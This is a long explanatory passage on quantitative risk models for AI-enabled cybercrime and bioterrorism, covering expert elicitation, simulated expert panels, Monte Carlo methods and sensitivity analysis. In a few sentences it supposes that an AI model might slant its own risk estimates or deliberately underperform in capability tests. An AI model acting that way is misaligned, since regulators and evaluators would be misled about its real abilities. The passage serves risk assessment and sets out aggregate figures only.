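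The analyst repeats the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. Suppose, in an invented example, that attackers without AI pass a step 20% of the time, and an expert's answers for the five tasks are 20%, 24%, 35%, 50% and 60%. If a new model can solve the third task but not the fourth, the estimate is 35%, or 1.75 times the baseline. For a model whose ability is halfway between those tasks, the analyst can interpolate to get 42.5%. The experts answer once, and analysts can then use each new model's score to find its estimate.

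In an earlier study, Murray and others asked this question about one step in a cyber attack, where the chance of success without AI was 25%. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, put the same question to two panels of simulated experts and compared their estimates with those of the two original human panels. Across the four panels, the average estimate was between 27% and 34% for the easiest task and between 38% and 82% for the hardest. The panels agreed that AI raises the chance of success but differed widely on how much, especially for the more capable systems that a regulator would worry about most.

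The scale assumes that a model able to solve a hard task can also solve easier ones, so a model that solves one hard task but fails several easier ones has no clear place on it. Each quantity also depends on a single benchmark, because using two would require an answer for every pair of levels, or 25 answers instead of five. Since the question assumes full access, the analyst has to account separately for safeguards and the release condition.

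### One round of elicitation

Expert elicitation is a structured way of collecting experts' estimates. The classic procedure is the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s. Experts privately give their estimates and reasons, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their estimates. This repeats until the estimates settle. Anonymity helps because people often defer to a famous or confident colleague. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues, 2026).

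Murray and colleagues use a variant of Delphi called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). Unlike in classic Delphi, the experts talk to each other directly and don't have to reach a consensus. A round goes as follows.

1. **Training.** Many specialists have never had to express what they know as probabilities. The organisers give them advice on forecasting, precise definitions of the questions and a few practice exercises.
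2. **Private estimates.** Each expert receives the whole risk model and the background evidence. For every quantity and level of AI ability, the expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence (from 50% to 100%) that the range contains the true value. An expert might answer 10%, 40%, 20% and 70% confident. Letting experts set the range first and then say how sure they are of it is supposed to reduce overconfidence.
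3. **Discussion.** The facilitators show the group's answers and spend most of the time on the largest disagreements. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, question the experts about their reasons.
4. **Revision.** The experts privately give a second set of estimates. They are free to keep their first answers.
5. **Pooling.** The analyst combines the second set.

Experts sometimes disagree because they have interpreted the question differently. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a discussion of these models on the forum LessWrong, mentions that this often happens even with very narrow questions.

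All this takes a lot of work. The cyber team approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The scenario they assessed had ten quantities, each estimated at five levels of AI ability, so every expert gave 50 best guesses per round, along with ranges and reasons. To save effort, the team does not ask about uplift for steps that attackers already pass at least 85% of the time. Even so, one risk model can take up to a month of part-time work, and the human panel covered only one of the nine scenarios. A panel for biological misuse would be harder to find, because Murray and colleagues expect fewer people to know both biology and AI well.

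The experts also made mistakes. One apparently ignored the baseline they were supposed to adjust and gave a value only a third as large. Another gave identical answers for every level of AI ability. The experts disagreed much more about numbers of attackers and amounts of damage than about probabilities, perhaps because a probability can't go above 100%.

### Pooling and calibration

The result can depend heavily on how the analyst pools the experts' answers. Suppose two experts each judge two steps that an attacker must pass. One gives 10% for both steps and the other gives 50% for both. If the analyst averages the experts first, each step gets 30% and the plan succeeds 9% of the time. If the analyst instead multiplies each expert's answers first, the results are 1% and 25%, which average 13%. Averaging step by step loses the fact that an expert who gives a low probability for one step tends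 to give low probabilities for the others. Murray and colleagues avoid this by picking one expert at random, with equal chances, using all of that expert's answers together, and then repeating with another random pick.

Equal weights make sense if nobody knows which experts are better. Analysts use calibration scoring to try to find out. An expert is well calibrated if events they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time, and if their 90% ranges contain the truth about 90% of the time. The analyst can ask 20 questions with known answers and count how many of the answers fall inside the expert's 90% ranges. About 18 should, and an expert whose ranges contain only 10 is overconfident.

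Analysts score probabilities by grouping similar ones and comparing each group with what happened. Suppose an expert gives 20% to 50 events, of which 15 happen, and 70% to another 50, of which 35 happen. The first group is off by ten percentage points and the second by none, so the average calibration error is five points. Good calibration isn't enough, since someone who always gives the overall average can be perfectly calibrated and know nothing about individual cases. The Brier score also measures how well an expert tells likely events from unlikely ones. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower scores are better. Some procedures, such as Roger Cooke's classical model, give more weight to experts who do well on test questions.

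Such scores are a poor measure of skill at estimating very small probabilities. If an event really happens 0.1% of the time, an expert who says 1% is wrong by a factor of ten, but the error worsens their Brier score by less than 0.0001 on average. Detecting a difference that small would take an impractical number of questions. There are also no past catastrophic biological attacks to score estimates against, so analysts have to hope that skill on other questions carries over.

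The cyber team had no known answers to check the estimates against, so it looked at whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they arguably should if they respect their colleagues' judgement. The correlation averaged 0.38 across experts and ranged from 0.08 to 0.8. This tests consistency rather than accuracy, since the whole group could be wrong.

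### Language models as simulated experts

Expert panels are too slow and expensive for most risk models. According to Lorenz and Fritz, a three-round Delphi study usually takes three to four months, and a 1990 assessment of five American nuclear plants involved several hundred experts over multiple years. Murray and colleagues therefore used a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, to estimate uplift in their cyber scenarios. They had it answer as five characters with different cybersecurity backgrounds, and a human specialist then checked the answers for implausible values.

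The best evidence for simulated experts comes from questions with known answers. Lorenz and Fritz asked panels of them to predict how often an AI agent would succeed on a cyber benchmark, given the results of other agents. For two leading models of 2025, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was between 0.91 and 0.98 on three benchmarks. The average error was about five percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points when the other agents' average score was used as the prediction. But when the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation turned negative on two of the three. The predictions mostly depended on prior knowledge of particular AI systems, which may not help much in predicting what a criminal would do with one.

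Their probability estimates are also fairly close to those of human experts. In the cyber study, their estimates for the steps of an attack were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. In the earlier study of a single step, one simulated panel differed from one of the human panels by five percentage points on average, while the two human panels differed from each other by almost 17.

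Another advantage of a simulated panel is that analysts can rerun it without having to persuade human experts to come back. Lorenz and Fritz found their panel's estimates of ransom payments oddly low and traced the problem to the instructions, which listed both the share of victims who pay and the amount they pay. Most of the simulated experts had multiplied the two, although the question was about the amount alone. After the researchers reworded the question and ran it again, one model's answers came within 6% of the human median.

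The results are worse for quantities without an upper limit, such as the number of attackers. Simulated experts' estimates of these quantities were up to 70% lower than human experts' estimates, and the human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated estimate. Lorenz and Fritz also repeated a study of how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level. For 2050 under high warming, the simulated panels' medians were about half the human panel's median.

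The simulated experts' plausible ranges are also a problem. In the benchmark tests, they contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. In some cyber scenarios, they were narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges, which is partly why the expected harm fell when attackers gained AI. This fall is probably an artefact in most cases, although the simulated experts also argued that current AI tools could mislead attackers or slow them down.

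Five characters played by one model are less independent than five experts. Estimates from characters played by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and by only 0.5 after the characters saw a summary of each other's answers. Estimates from the same character played by different models still differed by 4.4 points. An analyst who wants a second opinion should therefore change the model, not just the character, although even different models have learned from much of the same text.

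Jackson and colleagues raise the objection that the method is circular, because AI systems are estimating the risk of systems like themselves. A more capable system might recognise what its answers are for and slant them. Policymakers may also trust a human panel more, regardless of the scores. For now it seems reasonable to use simulated experts to find unclear questions and fill in minor inputs, and to have human experts estimate the number of attackers, the amount of damage and rare extremes. None of these comparisons covered biological misuse.

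### Monte Carlo simulation

Once the analyst has a range for every input, Monte Carlo simulation can combine them into a range for the result. It draws a random value for each input from its distribution, calculates the harm, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a distribution of results. Multiplying all the low ends together and all the high ends together would give too wide a range, because the inputs are unlikely to all be at their extremes at once.

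First, each expert's answers have to become a distribution. Murray and colleagues use beta distributions for probabilities, which stay between 0 and 1 and can lean either way. For quantities such as the number of attacks, they use the related PERT distribution, which has a minimum a, a most likely value m and a maximum b. Its mean is

μ = (a + 4m + b) / 6

If the minimum is 100 attacks, the most likely number (the best guess) is 200 and the maximum is 900, the mean is 300. The mean is higher than the best guess because the maximum is further from the best guess than the minimum is. An analyst therefore can't just multiply everyone's best guesses.

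For quantities that could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, a lognormal distribution is often more convenient. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the quantity follows the familiar bell curve. Suppose an analyst is unsure of two things, the yearly probability of a successful biological attack and the average number of deaths such an attack would cause. The figures are invented. The probability has a median of 0.1% and a 90% credible interval from 0.01% to 1%. The death toll has a median of 1 million and a 90% interval from 0.1 million to 10 million. Since 90% of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre, the standard deviation of each logarithm is

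σ = ln(10) / 1.645 ≈ 1.4

For each draw, the computer picks two independent random numbers, z₁ and z₂, from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and calculates

probability = 0.001 × e^(1.4 × z₁)

deaths = 1,000,000 × e^(1.4 × z₂)

Multiplying the two gives the expected deaths a year for that draw. Four draws might look like this:

| Draw | Yearly probability | Deaths per attack | Expected deaths a year |
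|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025% | 2.0 million | 500 |
| 2 | 0.31% | 660,000 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 1.6% | 8.2 million | 130,000 |
| 4 | 0.057% | 190,000 | 110 |

The median of these four results is 1,250, but their mean is over 30,000 because of the third draw. Over many draws, the median settles at 1,000 deaths a year and the mean at about 7,100, with a 90% interval from about 39 to 26,000. In this simple case the analyst can check the mean by hand. The mean of a lognormal distribution is its median times e^(σ²/2), a factor of about 2.66 here. The mean probability is therefore about 0.27% and the mean death toll about 2.66 million, and their product is about 7,100. Monte Carlo simulation is necessary when a model has several kinds of distribution and a mixture of AND and OR gates.

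The mean takes many more draws to estimate precisely than the median, because it depends on rare, very large results. With 1,000 draws, its standard error is about 1,600 deaths, more than a fifth of the mean. With 10,000 draws, it is about 500. More draws reduce the simulation's random error but don't correct errors in the inputs.

### Median or mean

A regulator weighing a safeguard against its cost needs the mean, because expected harm is a mean. A safeguard that halves the risk in the example prevents about 3,550 expected deaths a year. A regulator who used the median would estimate 500 and undervalue the safeguard by a factor of seven. The same applies to the probability of a successful attack next year, which is 0.27% given the analyst's uncertainty, not 0.1%.

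But the mean on its own is misleading too. About 84% of the draws fall below it, so it isn't a typical estimate. The highest 5% of draws account for about 63% of it, so it depends heavily on the least certain part of the distribution. Widening the input intervals from a factor of 10 either side to a factor of 20, while keeping both medians the same, would raise the mean from 7,100 to about 27,000 but leave the overall median at 1,000. The mean would also rise if the two inputs were positively correlated, for example because whatever makes an attack more likely to succeed also makes it deadlier. A correlation of 0.5 between their logarithms would bring the mean to about 19,000, again without changing the median.

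A regulator should see the mean, the median and the interval. When the mean is seven times the median, the case for a safeguard depends on a minority of very bad possibilities, and the regulator should ask how good the evidence for them is. Surveys that report only medians don't reveal this dependence. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, for instance, reports a median expert estimate of 0.3% a year for a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths, but the mean across experts could be much higher.

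The interval from 39 to 26,000 reflects the analyst's uncertainty about the average number of deaths per year, not variation from one year to the next. In more than 99% of years, nobody would die from such an attack. To draw an exceedance curve, the analyst needs a second simulation inside the first, which generates many years for each draw of the inputs, with an attack in some years and a different number of deaths in each attack. Murray and colleagues mention this option but use a single simulation for simplicity. They acknowledge that their method probably underestimates the total risk when damage is heavy-tailed, and they recommend modelling the tail separately, which is essential for biological misuse.

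### Sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis shows which inputs the result depends on most. The simplest kind changes one input at a time. In the biological example, raising the probability from 0.01% to 1% while holding deaths at 1 million raises the result from 100 to 10,000 deaths a year. Moving deaths across their interval while holding the probability at 0.1% gives the same range, so better evidence on either input would be about equally valuable. This method misses the effect of changing both inputs together, which gives 100,000 deaths a year when both are at the top of their intervals.

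A more thorough method, the Borgonovo index, compares the whole distribution of results with the distribution after fixing one input. The more the distribution changes, the more that input contributes to the uncertainty. In the cyber models, the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success, and damage all contributed similar amounts, so no single piece of research would narrow the estimate much.

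Shapley attribution answers a different question, which is how much of the increase in risk comes from each input. It originated in game theory as a way to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members. In the example of the gangs that attack small firms, AI raised attempts by 50%, the success rate by 60% and the damage per success by 25%, which together added $2 million a year. The contribution of the extra attempts depends on what has already changed. They add $500,000 if they come first, $800,000 after the rise in success, $625,000 after the rise in damage, and $1 million if they come last. The Shapley value is the average over all six possible orders:

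(2 × $500,000 + $800,000 + $625,000 + 2 × $1,000,000) / 6 = $737,500

The same calculation gives $850,000 for the higher success rate and $412,500 for the greater damage. The three amounts add up to exactly $2 million. This total includes the $650,000 that comes from the changes happening together, which the method divides among them by convention.

Because their models multiply the inputs, Murray and colleagues do the attribution on logarithms. An input's share then depends only on the ratio by which it grew:

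share of input i = ln(value with AI / baseline value) / sum of the absolute values of these logarithms for all inputs

For the gangs, this gives 37% to attempts, 43% to success and 20% to damage, almost the same shares as in dollars. If AI makes an input smaller, that input's share is negative. The shares can help a regulator choose between safeguards. If attempts have a large share, the regulator has reason to look at who gets access to the model, and if success does, at what the model will help with.

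Jackson and colleagues suggest using these methods to check the quality of a risk model when there are no outcomes to compare it with. If a large change in an input hardly affects the result, an error in that input matters less. If the ranking of inputs stays the same with a different group of experts, the risk model is at least stable. It could still be wrong, because these checks only vary the inputs that the analyst included. For example, the estimates for every step may be too low if testers failed to draw out an AI model's full ability, or if the AI model deliberately underperformed. Sensitivity analysis will not reveal this unless the analyst adds the reliability of the tests as an input. Murray and colleagues expect that this input would matter more than any other.

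## Modelling AI-assisted cyber attacks, where incident data exist

Cybercrime is common enough for analysts to compare parts of a risk model with real events. Anterola and colleagues note that the FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024. Analysts can also survey victims and look up the damage from past attacks. These data don't directly show how much harm AI has added, but analysts can use them to detect a baseline that is badly wrong or a forecast that is far too high.

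### What cybercrime costs

Published estimates of the yearly cost of cybercrime range from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars. Some come from security companies, which get publicity from large figures. In *Global Cybercrime Damages*, Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) reviewed 27 estimates for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and then made their own. They scaled up a British government survey of businesses and an American academic survey of individuals to the whole world, then added global spending on cybersecurity. They estimated that individuals lose about $200 billion a year, businesses lose another $200 billion, including recovery costs, and cybersecurity spending adds $100 billion. The total is about $500 billion, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It excludes stolen intellectual property, damaged reputations and business lost during an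 attack, which are harder to measure.

Losses reported in complaints to the FBI add up to $16.6 billion, about 3% of that total. The FBI figure is smaller partly because it doesn't cover the whole world or include spending on defence, and partly because many victims never file a complaint. Using it as the global baseline would make every later estimate of added harm about thirty times smaller.

Murray and colleagues argue that numerical predictions are useful because events can contradict them. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures show no rise, analysts should review the model. A tenfold rise from a baseline of $500 billion would be hard to miss. But Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that the data are too incomplete to show a modest rise. Even a 20% increase, or $100 billion, is small compared with the uncertainty in the baseline, and definitions of cybercrime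 change over time. The data could therefore refute a claim that AI has multiplied cybercrime, but not a claim that AI has increased it by 10% or 20%. To detect smaller effects, Lukosiute and colleagues suggest looking for AI-generated code in malware, discussion of AI tools on criminal forums, and changes in the labour that fraud operations use.

### Nine attack models

Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of attack separately instead of starting from the total. They took their baseline figures from the security press, government agencies, police, security vendors and consultancies. Values for the same statistic often differed greatly between sources, and some quantities, such as ransom payments, change a lot from year to year.

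The table shows how expected harm changed when attackers had full access to the best AI of October 2025. The attacker classes are RAND's and run from 1 (amateurs) to 5 (the most capable states).

| Attacker class | Attack | Expected harm with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing and email fraud | Rises most |
| 2 | Data theft and extortion with bought passwords | Rises |
| 2 | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | Rises |
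| 3 | Overloading a service to take it offline | Rises |
| 3 | Ransomware against a small firm | Rises |
| 3 | Ransomware against a large firm | Falls |
| 4 | Sabotage of a small infrastructure facility | Rises |
| 4 | Sabotage of a large infrastructure facility | Rises |
| 5 | Espionage by a state | Falls |

The human panel assessed only ransomware against a small firm. All the other results come from simulated experts, including both falls, which are probably artefacts of their narrow ranges. According to the simulated experts, AI already helped phishing attackers research their targets and write personalised emails. For sabotage of large facilities, their responses were that current AI gave little help with sophisticated attacks, but that a system able to solve every benchmark task would probably help.

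There was no clear pattern by attacker skill, so the results don't show that AI mainly helps either amateurs or skilled attackers. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main reason for a change in harm. The simulated experts thought more attempts would increase the risk of getting caught and require more infrastructure. Among the steps of an attack, AI tended to help most with getting into the network, running malicious code and causing the final damage, although this varied a lot between scenarios.

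The researchers modelled two sizes of target for both ransomware and sabotage to test whether AI would let attackers move on to bigger victims. In the ransomware models, AI attracted more attackers to small firms but hardly any more to large ones. In the sabotage models, it attracted relatively more attackers to large facilities than to small ones, but successful attacks rose less at the large facilities. The researchers could not draw a firm conclusion from these results.

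The small-firm ransomware result has the best support, but it is very uncertain. The mean of the human panel's distribution was above the range of the middle half of the results, so a minority of very high estimates accounted for much of the expected harm. The simulated experts sometimes estimated less risk from an AI system that could solve a harder task than from one that could solve only an easier task, even though the instructions said that the first system could solve both. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

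The nine results also can't be added together to give the effect of AI on all cybercrime, because the scenarios are narrow and some overlap. For example, a criminal who steals passwords may sell them to a ransomware gang. The researchers suggest linking such models in future. They left out new defences because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders would.

### An indicator that covers a whole attack

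By July 2026, the best AI models scored about 93% on Cybench, one of the two benchmarks used in the nine risk models, so Anterola and colleagues needed a different indicator. They wanted one that tests whether an AI agent can combine its skills into a complete attack, because an agent may be good at individual puzzles but fail to carry out a long plan.

They chose a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) that the UK AI Security Institute uses for its tests. The attack takes 32 steps across a corporate network, and testers record how many steps the agent completes and how often it finishes the attack. GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average, with a smaller computing budget than later models had. No model released before 2026 finished the attack.

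| Model | Release | Average steps out of 32 | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

The last two models completed the same number of steps on average but differed in how often they completed every step. The completion count is therefore needed as well as the average to judge whether an attacker could carry out the whole plan.

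But ten attempts are too few to measure the completion rate precisely. The exact 95% interval for GPT-5.5's two completions runs from about 3% to 56%. Even if its true rate were exactly 20%, another ten attempts would produce a count other than two about 70% of the time, so small differences between reported counts for GPT-5.5 don't imply that one of them is wrong. Mythos Preview's count rose from three in an April report to six in a later evaluation. This could also be chance, since a model with a true rate of 45% would complete three or fewer of ten attempts about a quarter of the time, and six or more about as often.

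Anterola and colleagues propose stronger safeguards for any model whose completion rate is distinguishable from zero. To avoid relying on a single lucky run, they require the lower end of an exact confidence interval to be above zero. This doesn't protect against a lucky run, because one success is enough to put the lower end above zero. Requiring it to exceed 5% would take three successes in ten attempts. Failure is also uncertain evidence, since a model with a true completion rate of 26% would still fail all ten attempts about 5% of the time.

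Results also depend on the amount of computation. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the units of text a model processes, improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Reports of completion rates therefore need to state the token budget. These rates don't measure how often real criminals would succeed, because every test starts from the same point of access to the network and takes place in a controlled environment. The published comparison only covers models up to April 2026. Each generation has generally done better than the last, so newer models would probably complete the attack more often.

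### A calculation for all cybercrime

To estimate the total harm AI might add, Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion baseline among ten kinds of attack. For each, they make assumptions about how many more attempts AI would cause and what share of those would succeed. The calculation is for a model as capable as Mythos Preview that anyone can use through the developer's servers.

| Attack | Baseline harm | Extra attempts | Success rate of extra attempts | Added harm |
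|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account theft | $80 billion | 20% | 12% | $19.2 billion |
| Simple malware | $40 billion | 15% | 12% | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | $85 billion | 15% | 20% | $15 billion |
| Ransomware against small firms | $55 billion | 10% | 30% | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware against larger firms | $100 billion | 10% | 60% | $12 billion |
| Data theft from larger firms | $50 billion | 10% | 60% | $6 billion |
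| Four kinds of advanced attack | $90 billion | 2% to 5% | 1% or less | $0.25 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | | | $67.9 billion |

The phishing row starts with 80 million attempts a year and $10,000 of damage per successful attack. AI adds 20% more attempts, or 16 million, of which 12% succeed. That makes 1.92 million additional successful attacks and $19.2 billion of added harm. The first four rows, which cover less skilled attackers, account for $49.65 billion of added harm, or 73% of the total.

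The researchers compare the result with a limit of $1 billion a year. Added harm would fall below that limit only if safeguards reduced attackers' effective access to about 1.5% (1 / 67.9) of what they would have under public access. For a limit of $500 million, access would have to fall to about 0.7%.

### How much of the result survives

The researchers acknowledge that nearly all the inputs are their own guesses. Only the $500 billion total comes from an outside source. They chose the ten baseline amounts to add up to that total, so the match doesn't show that the individual amounts are right.

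Past incidents suggest that some of the baseline estimates are wrong. The baseline includes six successful attacks a year on critical infrastructure, at $3 billion each, and 1.2 national-scale attacks a year, at $10 billion each. But *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that NotPetya, plausibly the most damaging cyber attack ever, cost about $10 billion in 2017. The baseline implies more than one attack on that scale every year. Correcting this would hardly change the $67.9 billion, because advanced attacks contribute so little to it, but the table is unreliable for very large attacks.

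The 60% success rate for attacks on larger firms is Mythos Preview's completion rate on the range. Anterola and colleagues also estimated the success rate by multiplying probabilities for the individual steps, most of them borrowed from the small-firm ransomware model. This gave 8.4%, and they don't resolve the discrepancy. Using 8.4% would reduce the added harm from attacks on larger firms from $18 billion to $2.5 billion, and the total to about $52 billion.

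Another assumption makes the result too low, namely that AI raises the success rate of the extra attempts but not of attempts by attackers who were already active. If those attackers gained the same success rates in the first six rows, they would add another $96.5 billion, more than the original total. That figure may be too high, since some of them wouldn't use AI. But they have the most experience, so it is hard to defend assuming that AI wouldn't help them at all.

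Defence could make an even bigger difference. The calculation assumes that AI gives defenders no help, although the same abilities can find flaws before criminals do, filter out phishing and speed up the response to an attack. The researchers test this by cancelling part of the harm added by less skilled attackers:

| Share of low-skill added harm cancelled | Total added harm |
|---|---|
| 0% | $67.9 billion |
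| 25% | $55.5 billion |
| 50% | $43.1 billion |
| 75% | $30.7 billion |
| 100% | $18.25 billion |

Even the last row is far above $1 billion. But in this test, defenders can only cancel harm that AI has added, whereas better defences would also stop some of the attacks that would have happened anyway. Less skilled attackers cause $260 billion of the baseline harm, so if AI helped defenders prevent 26% of that, it would offset all the harm that AI had added. Lukosiute and colleagues think that AI's net effect on cybercrime could be beneficial. The $67.9 billion is therefore an estimate of the harm from attackers' use of AI, not of how much cybercrime will rise.

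The results also depend on the uncertain baseline. Across its 90% interval, the added harm rises from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion, and the allowed access falls from about 7% of public access to 0.7%. The calculation varies only the baseline, so the harm range isn't a credible interval for the added harm. The researchers did not run a Monte Carlo simulation.

The $1 billion limit comes from California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI whose definition of catastrophic risk covers more than $1 billion of property damage from a single incident. The $67.9 billion is a yearly total, mostly from small crimes. A hundred thousand phishing attacks at $10,000 each cost $1 billion, but they are not one incident. In the calculation, only the two most advanced kinds of attack cost more than $1 billion on average, and AI adds about 0.0026 successful attacks of these kinds a year, or one every 380 years.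 Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use the limit only as a reference point. A regulator applying the law would need an exceedance curve for single incidents.

After all these tests, Lukosiute and colleagues still conclude that attackers' use of a publicly available model this capable would add more than $1 billion of harm a year. No single change above overturns this conclusion, but combining the lowest baseline, complete cancellation of the low-skill harm and the 8.4% success rate reduces the total to about $550 million. The conclusion still seems likely to be right, mainly because $1 billion is small compared with the harm from existing cybercrime. According to Lukosiute and colleagues, an increase of about 0.2% would be enough. For the original total to stay below $1 billion, AI would have to increase phishing attempts by less than 0.3%, rather than 20%, and the increases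 in every other kind of attempt would have to shrink in the same proportion.

For the same reason, the conclusion doesn't help much in distinguishing between models. A model that never finishes the range still adds $49.9 billion, because the low-skill rows don't depend on the range. Each completion in ten attempts adds $3 billion, which gives $55.9 billion for GPT-5.5. Whether GPT-5.5 finished once, twice or three times makes little difference to the total. A regulator who relied on the $1 billion limit would restrict all of these models, including those that failed every attempt. Anterola and colleagues therefore base their proposed safeguard rule on the first full completions rather than on the dollar estimate.

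The calculation is less secure for restricted access. If only vetted customers can use the model, the added harm is $0.32 billion, more than 200 times less than with public access. That reduction depends on guesses about how well vetting and monitoring keep criminals out. Vetting would probably reduce the harm, but the calculation is not evidence that it would do so by a factor of 200.

### Rare, very large attacks

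The low figure for advanced attacks may also be misleading. Halstead and Righetti study worms, malicious programs that spread between computers on their own, focusing on those that destroy or lock data. They argue that the hardest part of making one is finding a way to break into widely used software without any action by the user. In April 2017, hackers leaked tools for doing this that an American intelligence agency had developed. Within two months, other attackers had used them in two worms, WannaCry and NotPetya. This suggests that attackers were willing to launch such worms but had lacked the tools.

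WannaCry and NotPetya could have done much more damage. WannaCry cost about $1 billion, but an accidental off switch stopped it after seven hours. NotPetya's makers had tried to limit the damage to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti think the worst versions of these attacks could have cost around $100 billion.

The researchers then asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters to suppose that an AI model with downloadable weights and no safeguards allowed a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop such tools with three months of full-time work. They combined estimates of attackers' abilities, their willingness to attack and the likely damage, and found that expected harm from the first major worm would rise by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. They also asked directly about the overall risk, in case the risk model had missed something. The median probability of at least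 one worm causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled.

Anterola and colleagues have no separate row for worms. Their four kinds of advanced attack add only $0.25 billion a year, or $0.5 billion if the weights are downloadable. The two studies assume different AI abilities, so they don't contradict each other, but the comparison shows how much a single omitted scenario could add. The worm estimate is also uncertain, because only 17 to 21 people answered each round of questions and they disagreed widely about how willing states would be to attack and how capable mid-level attackers are.

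The survey's median expert expected AI to reach the assumed ability in 2031, and its median superforecaster in 2029. They answered between July 2025 and January 2026, before Mythos Preview showed a large improvement in developing such tools. Halstead and Righetti do not think the condition has been met, because no version without strong safeguards is public, but they now consider both dates conservative.

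Past incidents provide little guidance on the very largest attacks. In a July 2026 report on the American power grid, part of GovAI's *Threat Modeling* collection, Matthew van der Merwe considers a catastrophic blackout that affects around 100 million people for about a week. That is roughly 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyber attack on a grid has caused.

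## Modelling an epidemic started by a lone attacker

There is no known case of an attacker deliberately starting an epidemic, so a model of that risk can't begin with yearly losses as the cyber models did. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, builds one from six separate estimates to work out what a capability result means for society. His central estimate is that if an AI system enabled another 10% of science graduates to make a dangerous virus, the probability of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1% a year.

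### What the model covers

Righetti defines a lone attacker as one person, or a group of up to five, who wants to cause harm and takes no orders from a terrorist organisation or a state. The attacker makes a known virus that spreads between people and deliberately releases it. The release counts as an epidemic only if it causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years. The 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five Americans, fall outside the definition because anthrax does not spread between people. So does Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, because more than five of its members took part.

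He chose transmissible agents because they could kill far more people than most alternatives, and lone attackers because they are among the least capable attackers today. AI could therefore help them more than it could help a state laboratory that already has experts.

Two hypothetical test results define the AI system. In a randomised trial, the share of science graduates who can make a virus of a set difficulty within three months is 10 percentage points higher with AI than without. In a second test, a panel of security specialists rates attack plans written with the AI's help at an average of seven out of nine. Teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in a 2023 study. The system does not refuse requests, so the results describe the risk before any safeguards.

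### The six parameters

Righetti multiplies six quantities:

expected deaths a year = A × L × O × R × E × D

- **A** is the number of people with a given level of education and enough money to buy the equipment.
- **L** is the share of them who could make the virus in a working laboratory if nobody interfered.
- **O** is the share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles outside the laboratory, such as avoiding detection.
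- **R** is the yearly probability that a member of the group tries, which means at least a month of work towards an epidemic.
- **E** is the probability that a release kills more than 10,000 people.
- **D** is the number of deaths if it does.

The first four differ between people with a PhD in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and everyone else.

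| Parameter | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L without AI | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| L with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| O, with or without AI | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| R without AI, per million people | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| R with AI, per million people | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

E is 20% and D is 2.5 million for all three groups, with or without AI.

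In his summary table, Righetti labels O as the share of attackers who would be "caught or stopped", the opposite of the definition above. But the body of his report defines it as the share who succeed. He also gives PhDs the higher figure because they can offer more convincing reasons for their work, which makes sense only if a higher figure means more success. His reported total of 89,000 people who could carry out an attack today is also much closer to the result if O is the share who succeed (about 97,500) than if it is the share stopped (232,500).

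### Reproducing the result

Multiplying A, L and O gives the number of capable people, and multiplying that by R gives the expected number of releases a year.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable people without AI | 19,500 | 52,000 | 26,000 | 97,500 |
| Releases a year without AI | 0.00585 | 0.00156 | 0.00026 | 0.00767 |
| Capable people with AI | 39,000 | 572,000 | 520,000 | 1,131,000 |
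| Releases a year with AI | 0.01170 | 0.03432 | 0.01040 | 0.05642 |

One in five releases causes an epidemic, so the yearly probability of an epidemic is 0.15% without AI and 1.13% with it. At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, the expected number of deaths a year is about 3,800 without AI and 28,200 with it.

Righetti instead ran a Monte Carlo simulation with a distribution for each input. These are his medians, with 90% credible intervals:

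| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Capable people | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) |
| Yearly probability of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

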